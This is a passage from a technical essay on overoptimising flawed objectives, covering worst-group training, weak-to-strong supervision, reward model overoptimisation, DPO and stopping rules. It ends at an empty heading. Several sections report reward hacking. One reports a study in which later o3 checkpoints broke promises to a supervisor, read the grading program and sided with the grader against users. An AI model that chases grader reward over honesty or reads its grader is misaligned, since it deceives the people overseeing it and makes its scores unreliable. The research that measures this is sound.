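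A fully trained network can fit both the common pattern and the exceptions in its training data, because it can memorise the exceptions. Regularisation prevents it from fitting everything, and the objective then determines which examples it fits badly. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses very little average accuracy. Under the worst-group objective, the model can't neglect a small group in this way, and regularisation mainly stops it from memorising the small groups.

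The results on CelebA were similar. Models trained on the average loss had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% with standard settings, 37.8% with a strong L2 penalty and 25.0% with early stopping. For models trained on the worst-group loss, the corresponding figures were 41.1%, 86.7% and 88.3%. With the average loss, the strong penalty raised average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%. A developer who chose settings by average validation accuracy would probably have preferred the strong penalty, even though it made the model less accurate on the worst group.

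Early stopping didn't cause the same harm on MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy barely changed when the model was trained on the average loss, from 65.7% to 66.0%, and rose from 66.4% to 77.7% when it was trained on the worst-group loss. Stronger L2 penalties didn't help there with either loss.

Sagawa and colleagues also ran a larger search in which they chose the L2 penalty and the stopping time by worst-group validation accuracy. This shows how much a developer can gain by measuring the right thing but still training on the wrong one. The worst-group test accuracies were:

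| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling from each group | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, choosing the best stopping time and penalty gained less than 4 points over standard settings, while also changing the objective gained more than 30. Using the right measurement to choose among models helped little when none of them had learned to handle the exceptions.

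The worst-group objective lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points in this comparison. It also requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect the misleading feature. The label can be imperfect, however. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy with a strong L2 penalty was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender itself and 37.8% with the average loss.

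### Strong models with weak teachers

Language models learn a great deal in pretraining, so they may already represent the intended pattern in a new task more accurately than whoever labels their training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model's errors are systematic flaws in the larger model's training data.

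They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60%, and so would recover none of the gap.

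Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%.

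The students did copy some errors. They often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning general patterns in the teacher's errors rather than simply memorising examples.

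Burns and colleagues tested what perfect early stopping could achieve by using the true labels to pick the best moment in each run. For predicting preferences, this typically raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points compared with training to the end. On the language datasets, it gained 15 points over training to the end and 10 over stopping at the best score on the teacher's labels. In the example with scores of 60% and 80%, a 15-point gain in the share recovered would add 3 points of accuracy. They note that noisy measurements may make their best scores slightly too high, and that using true labels to choose when to stop isn't a legitimate method when the aim is to do without them.

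Burns and colleagues achieved more by changing the training objective, adding a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the teacher. On the language datasets, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the stopping time less important. When the student was much larger than the teacher, stopping by true labels instead of the teacher's labels gained about 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the new term. The term didn't help on every dataset, and it sometimes made results worse when teacher and student were similar in size.

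Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller models' errors are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited training data. Human errors may be easier to copy, because a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may already represent human misjudgements well. It could then learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. The experiments may therefore make the problem look easier than it will be with human supervisors.

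### Later work on weak teachers

More recent studies also find that strong models overfit to weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) observed this in three series of large language models on two mathematics benchmarks. Removing wrongly labelled examples wasn't enough, because it could also lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the strong models then did poorly on hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and on some models it recovered the whole performance gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for strong models trained on weak labels and advises against training them too long.

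Theorists disagree about whether early stopping is necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, there is a stopping time at which the student fits every correct training label and none of the flipped ones. In analyses that assume unlimited weak labels, early stopping is essential because a fully trained student reproduces its teacher. But the paper shows that, with a finite sample, a student can outperform its teacher without early stopping.

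Another explanation is that the student already has knowledge the teacher lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. It attributes the improvement to complementary knowledge. A student that would score 60% alone might reach 75% with a teacher that scores 70%, if the two have learned different things. Moniri and Hassani describe a similar mechanism in theory, in which the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and its own pretraining supplies harder ones that the teacher can't represent. This lets the student avoid the limit on students that learn only from a teacher's labels.

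The teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good the student will be. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear students, including early-stopped ones. The student's error depends on how much of the teacher's error training passes on to it. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

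They also show that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal whether a student will improve on its teacher. They construct two possible truths that are both consistent with the same inputs, teacher's labels and student's answers. The student does worse than its teacher under the first, with a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25, and better under the second, with 8.25 against 11.25.

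## What happens when a language model is trained too long against a flawed reward?

In experiments where a language model is trained against a flawed reward, the quality of its answers typically rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them. Training can therefore lead it to new kinds of answer that the reward model overrates, including some unlike anything the reward model learned from. This differs from training a classifier on a fixed set of labels, where the classifier can only copy the errors in those labels.

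### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers plot this rise and fall against the policy's distance from the starting model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, in units called nats:

KL = sum over all answers *y* of π(*y*) × ln( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) )

Here π(*y*) is the trained model's probability of giving answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the starting model's. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives the first answer, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

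Best-of-*n* sampling optimises a reward without any training. The starting model writes *n* answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, the distance from the starting model is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This follows from ranking all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank *u*, but the best of *n* has rank *u* with density *nu*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-*n* answers, which is ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. That average is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Best-of-10 is therefore 1.4 nats from the starting model, best-of-1,000 is 5.9, and best-of-60,000 is only 10.0.

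### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point on such a curve. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-*n* and by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

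One of the paper's examples uses a proxy with 12 million parameters to score answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold reward. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold reward. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and it scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and here it rated the pothole slightly above the right answer.

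Single questions give erratic results like these, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If *D* is the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average reward is set to zero, the curves are

best-of-*n*: gold reward = *D*(*a* − *bD*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *D*(*a* − *b* ln *D*)

The constants *a* and *b* (unrelated to the *a* and *b* of the least-squares model) differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

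The square root is used because it makes the gain from a perfect reward model roughly proportional to *D*. The best of *n* draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above average, and for large *n* the KL divergence is close to ln *n* − 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a matching limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy at a distance of *K* nats can gain more than σ√(2*K*).

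### Where the curves peak

For best-of-*n*, the slope of the gold reward is *a* − 2*bD*, which is zero at

*D* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold reward is *a*²/(4*b*)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* ln *D* − *b*, which is zero at

*D* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gold reward is *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1)

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 for both (illustrative values, not measured ones), best-of-*n* peaks at *D* = 1, or 1 nat, with a gold reward of 0.5. This corresponds to choosing among about 6 answers. By 4 nats, or about 147 answers, the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning peaks at *D* = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36, and loses the whole gain by 55 nats.

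The formulas also show how much gain is lost by missing the peak. If optimisation goes *c* times as far as the best *D*, it keeps a share *c*(2 − *c*) of the peak gain for best-of-*n* and *c*(1 − ln *c*) for reinforcement learning, whatever *a* and *b* are. Going half as far as the peak keeps 75% of the gain for best-of-*n* and 85% for reinforcement learning. Going twice as far keeps none of it for best-of-*n* and 61% for reinforcement learning, so doubling the best distance loses much more than halving it. Missing the peak by the same distance on either side loses about the same amount, however, since going 1.5 times as far keeps 75% for best-of-*n* and 89% for reinforcement learning.

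In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, *D*, was therefore roughly proportional to training time, so the curve can be read as showing what happens as training continues.

However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

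### Why random error can't explain the fall

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the proxy overstates gains by a constant factor. In the earlier essay example, every extra 10 points on the proxy corresponded to 8 points of quality on average, whether the essay was ordinary or exceptional. More noise would shrink those 8 points towards zero but never make them negative, so stronger optimisation would always help a little. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for non-normal error that never exceeds a small bound.

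In their experiments, though, gold reward fell while proxy reward was still rising. Either very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, or the errors depended on what was in the answers. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation, called extremal Goodhart, and think that *b* mostly reflects it. They think random error instead explains why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward from the beginning.

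### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models were more robust. In the reinforcement learning runs, reward models of every size could be fitted with the same *a*, while *b* fell smoothly as model size increased. The peak is sensitive to *b*. In the illustration above, reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold reward by about a third.

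More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and didn't change the gold reward after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a clearly higher gold reward.

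Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It started out better and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting model but did not change the gold reward at any given distance from it. In effect, it was a form of early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The researchers caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

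They found no clean formula for the effect of data, which Aouad and colleagues have since supplied. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

√( min( ln *M*, *K* ) )

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the distance allowed, in nats. This explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. A policy that knows nothing about any other answer can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of 2*M* normal draws improves only with √(ln *M*).

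The amount of optimisation that can be justified therefore grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln *M*) by about 11% and justifies letting the policy move only about 2.3 nats further. Aouad and colleagues' theory also assumes that the comparisons reflect the gold reward, apart from random mistakes, so it doesn't cover biases shared by the people who make them.

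### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can also pause, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts if training covers a total distance *D* in *k* equal rounds. Each round covers *D*/*k* and gains (*D*/*k*)(*a* − *b* ln(*D*/*k*)), so together the rounds gain

*D*(*a* − *b* ln *D* + *b* ln *k*)

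Retraining thus adds *bD* ln *k*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *D* = 2.72, four rounds raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24. But the formula implies that enough rounds could raise the gold reward without limit, which can't be right. The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. Retraining also doesn't correct the slower early rise that they attribute to random error.

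*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation diminished from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limits how far the policy can improve.

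### Training against an exact true reward

A gold reward model has flaws of its own, so it would be better to know the true reward exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where that is possible. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's requests according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the agent's past violations. A language model has to explain each decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all those features and no others.

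Arunkumar and colleagues trained models of 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on the true reward or on one of several flawed versions. The true reward was 0.731 at the start of every run. The table shows the scores at the end:

| Reward used in training | Final score on that reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
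| Does the explanation cite the relevant features? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards don't penalise irrelevant features, so the models learned to pad their explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. With both rewards, the models ended up worse than before training, which meets even Sohl-Dickstein's stricter definition of strong Goodhart.

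The last reward failed differently, because nearly every explanation already stated the right decision and so got full marks. With this training method, the model learns only from differences between scores, so it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward hardly changed, and stopping earlier would have made no difference.

Some flaws did no harm. One version of the reward couldn't distinguish between closely related features, but it scored the worse of two explanations higher only 3% of the time, compared with 21% for the reward in the second row. The true reward still rose, to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. This supports the earlier point that a proxy's ordering of outputs matters more than its exact scores. The reward in the second row did damage in every repetition with other models and settings, but the amount varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

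### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some training methods use people's comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of answers, with *w* the preferred one and *l* the other, it minimises

−ln σ( β [ ln( π(*w*)/π₀(*w*) ) − ln( π(*l*)/π₀(*l*) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model. With no separate reward model to exploit, one might expect no over-optimisation.

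Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used each method, with seven values of β, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. As in Burns and colleagues' experiments with weak teachers, the decline began before the models had seen any example twice.

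Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when the win rate judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward. A simple quadratic in *D* fitted about equally well, so the results don't show which formula is right. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest deteriorated less and showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline. Under DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had little or no correlation with its win rate.

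Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and the other favouring the second over the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats these two answers equally, and it doesn't depend on the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two is therefore optimal, but so is one that gives almost all its probability to the third, which nobody has judged. Real data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to untested ones without increasing the loss.

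### Which reward errors do harm?

A reward model can be wrong about many answers without affecting training much. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by what they do to the true reward during training. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a separate score that determines its probability, and training raises that score at a rate of

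probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Each output's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The mediocre output's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the best output's at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. As the policy moves towards the mediocre output, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output's score then rises very slowly, because its probability is tiny and its reward is only slightly above the average. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall in this way for an arbitrarily long time, even though every reward is correct.

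Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average falls to −0.98, and the best output is the only one whose score rises. The error has *helped*. The full classification is:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad output |
| A bad output that is more probable than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: training slows down or stalls |
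| An output gets a wrong reward that is below the starting model's average | Harmless, unless it is the best output |
| A very improbable output gets a wrong reward | Harmless |
| A mediocre output that is more probable than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling there |

Reward errors on outputs the model rarely produces are guaranteed to stay harmless only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues' proof requires an output's starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An output above that limit won't necessarily cause trouble, but the result suggests one way early stopping helps, since a rare exploit has less time to become common. But stopping is a mistake when the policy has stalled at a mediocre output, because a better one is still within reach even though the reward is flat and training looks finished.

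The classification also affects how developers choose reward models. Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. An adjusted accuracy that ignored some of the harmless mistakes usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will work in training.

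### What developers have seen

The Chinese company DeepSeek limited how long it trained its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, against a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the second stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps. Fixed rules checked answers to mathematics and programming problems, and reward models trained on preferences and safety labels scored answers to general questions. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. In one run, the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

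This is early stopping applied to one part of the reward. DeepSeek also changed the proxy itself by keeping preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data similar in length. For reasoning problems, it avoided learned reward models because it considered them too easy to exploit in large-scale training and thought that repeatedly retraining them would take too many resources.

Rewards that a program computes can fail in the same way. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One measured how well the answer matched the correct one, and the others rewarded or penalised habits, such as basing answers on the retrieved text or repeating searches. At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched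 the correct ones. By step 1,000, the agent was earning points for good habits and its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%.

Around step 1,300 the run collapsed into excessively long outputs. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again about a hundred steps later, which suggested that the cause was the reward rather than the length limit. The exact size of the earlier fall is uncertain, because two evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the fall. But other search agents have shown a similar pattern. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, the score for correct formatting rose steadily while the score for correct answers went up and down without improving.

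*LongTraceRL* (2026) reports a stranger case, in which rewarding intermediate steps every time, rather than only when the final answer was right, led to a higher total reward even though both of its parts were lower. A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer adds 0.7 to the reward and good intermediate steps add up to 0.3. If steps count only when the answer is right, a model that is right 60% of the time and averages 80% of the marks for its steps gets an average reward of 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.24) = 0.56. If steps always count, a model that is right only 55% of the time and averages 70% of the marks for its steps gets 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.60. The second model is worse in both respects but has the higher reward. In the actual experiment, rewarding steps every time lowered the average benchmark score from 59.0 to 57.1. All three projects ended up rewarding the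 secondary qualities only, or mainly, when the answer was correct.

### Early and late versions of o3

Longer training may also change how a model responds to the grader, the program that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not apply to the released model.

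They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a situation where it needed that tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

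| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the documents had taught it about the grader. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Another 14 tests used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. But only two of the four main programming tests showed a clear increase, and the other two gave mixed evidence.

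Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They didn't compare o3's reward with its true performance over the training run, so we can't tell from the study whether training went on too long or whether an earlier version would have been better overall.

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may break down for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They left this case, called adversarial Goodhart, out of their analysis because their own models weren't that capable. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it, and some reasoned explicitly about how to satisfy it. If a model behaves well because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, its scores can be excellent throughout training and still be a poor guide to what it will do when it believes something else.

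## Can one tell when to stop without measuring the true goal?

As in the least-squares model, the proxy alone can't show when to stop, so any reliable stopping rule needs some information about the true goal, such as a sample of true scores or an assumption about how far the proxy departs from the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule from an assumption of this kind about the proxy and proves that, if the assumption holds, training stops before the true reward starts to fall.

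### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues study small decision problems in which an agent is in one of a finite number of states, such as the squares of a grid. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to another state. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

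For each state and action, one can calculate how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later visits in the same way. With two states and two actions, this gives four numbers, such as (4, 2, 1, 3). These frequencies always add up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The policy's total expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 2), this policy's total is 4 + 6 = 10.

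Each list of frequencies is a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides, like a polygon or a cube. Each corner represents a policy that never chooses at random. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon, because only two of the four frequencies can vary freely.

A reward function is also a list of four numbers, so it defines a direction in the same space, the one in which total reward rises fastest. Any part of this direction perpendicular to the plane containing the polygon adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the researchers remove it by projecting the reward onto the plane. They measure the disagreement between the proxy and the true reward as the angle between their projections. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° moving straight along the proxy leaves the true reward unchanged.

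### Why the true reward starts to fall

Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, as many real algorithms roughly do. Inside the polytope, the policy moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually the path hits a face, where the frequency of some action has reached zero. Training then continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower the true reward.

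For example, suppose both projected rewards have length 1, and the path hits an edge of the polygon whose perpendicular is 20° from the proxy. The path turns by 70°, and the proxy now rises by sin 20° = 0.34 per unit of movement instead of 1. The true reward changes at a rate equal to the cosine of its angle to the path:

| Direction of the true reward | Rate before the turn | Rate after the turn |
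|---|---|---|
| 10° from the proxy, on the side away from the turn | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 30° from the proxy, on the side away from the turn | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| 30° from the proxy, on the side towards the turn | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The proxy curve is the same in all three cases. One can tell from the drop in its slope that training has changed direction, but not whether the true reward is now falling.

Each further turn in the path makes a fall in the true reward more likely. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along such a path. If the path next hits an edge whose perpendicular is only 5° from the proxy, even a true reward 10° from the proxy can start to fall.

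### The stopping rule

Suppose someone knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy from the path, so its angle to the path is the proxy's angle plus θ. The true reward falls if this sum exceeds 90°, which can happen only if the cosine of the proxy's angle to the path is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step on which

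gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy reward

Distance here means the straight-line distance between two lists of frequencies. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the other way round, but its theorem and proof support this version.)

In the polygon example, a bound of 10° gives a threshold of 0.17. After the turn, the proxy gains 0.34 per unit, which is above the threshold, so training continues, and the true reward can't yet be falling. A bound of 30° raises the threshold to 0.5, so training stops at the turn. A bound of 90° raises it to 1, which only movement straight along the proxy can reach. Training would then stop at the first turn, or almost immediately if the path curves from the beginning.

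If the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. If the gain sometimes increases, the rule may stop at a worse point, but still before the true reward falls. The researchers also derive a training objective for finding the best worst case among all policies, not only those on the path. It rewards the part of a policy's frequency list that lies along the proxy and subtracts tan θ times the part at right angles to it. This regularises more or less strongly depending on the suspected error in the proxy, and it needs the same bound.

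However, the actual case is usually better than the worst case. With a bound of 30°, the rule stops at the turn even if the true reward lies on the favourable side, where further training would have gained 0.77 per unit.

### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and problems with random transitions. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in varying amounts of the other. They increased the strength of optimisation by making the policy less random.

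In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger and earlier falls. The number of states made no significant difference, so the problem doesn't seem to disappear in larger environments.

The researchers knew both the true and proxy rewards, so they could give the rule the correct angle between them. With the correct angle, the true reward never fell in the experiments, but the rule often stopped much too early. The table shows how much true reward this lost under one of two ways of varying optimisation strength. The other way gave similar results.

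| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff to avoid | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

In some runs the loss was negative, meaning the rule increased the true reward. This was more common when full training would have caused a large fall. Among the runs with a fall, a fitted line puts the average loss from stopping early at 39% when the fall was tiny, and at zero when the fall was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, though individual runs varied widely. Small falls were much more common than large ones, so in these environments the rule gave up a lot of true reward to protect against a fall. It makes most sense where a fall in true reward would be far worse than mediocre performance.

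### Where would the angle come from?

Choosing a bound on the angle requires some knowledge of the true goal. Suppose that in the polygon example the angle is 30° but the developer believes it is at most 10°. Training then continues past the turn, and the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit of movement. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A bound that is too high preserves the guarantee but stops training even earlier.

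Checking a model's ordinary outputs may not reveal the angle. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, of which 50 are good, with a true reward of 1, and 50 are bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores 90 correctly but reverses the scores of five good answers and five bad ones. The cosine of the angle is then (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8, so the angle is 37°. If the starting model almost never gives any of those ten answers, a check of its outputs will show the proxy agreeing perfectly with the true reward. The estimated angle is 0°, and a stopping rule that uses this estimate as its bound never stops training, which is another case of extremal Goodhart. The angle gives equal weight to every action in every state, however rare, whereas a sample of outputs mostly covers the common ones.

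The exact rule is also impractical for language models. The state of a language model is the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to list a frequency for each. The researchers suggest estimating frequencies from samples in large problems, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The KL divergence that engineers usually track can't simply replace the distance in the rule, because the proof relies on straight-line distance.

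If true judgements are available but expensive, a developer could still use the rule to decide when to ask for them. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the developer trains until the rule's stopping point, uses true feedback to get a better proxy and a tighter bound, and then resumes training. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that every bound is correct and the bounds shrink towards zero.

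### Finding the peak from true scores

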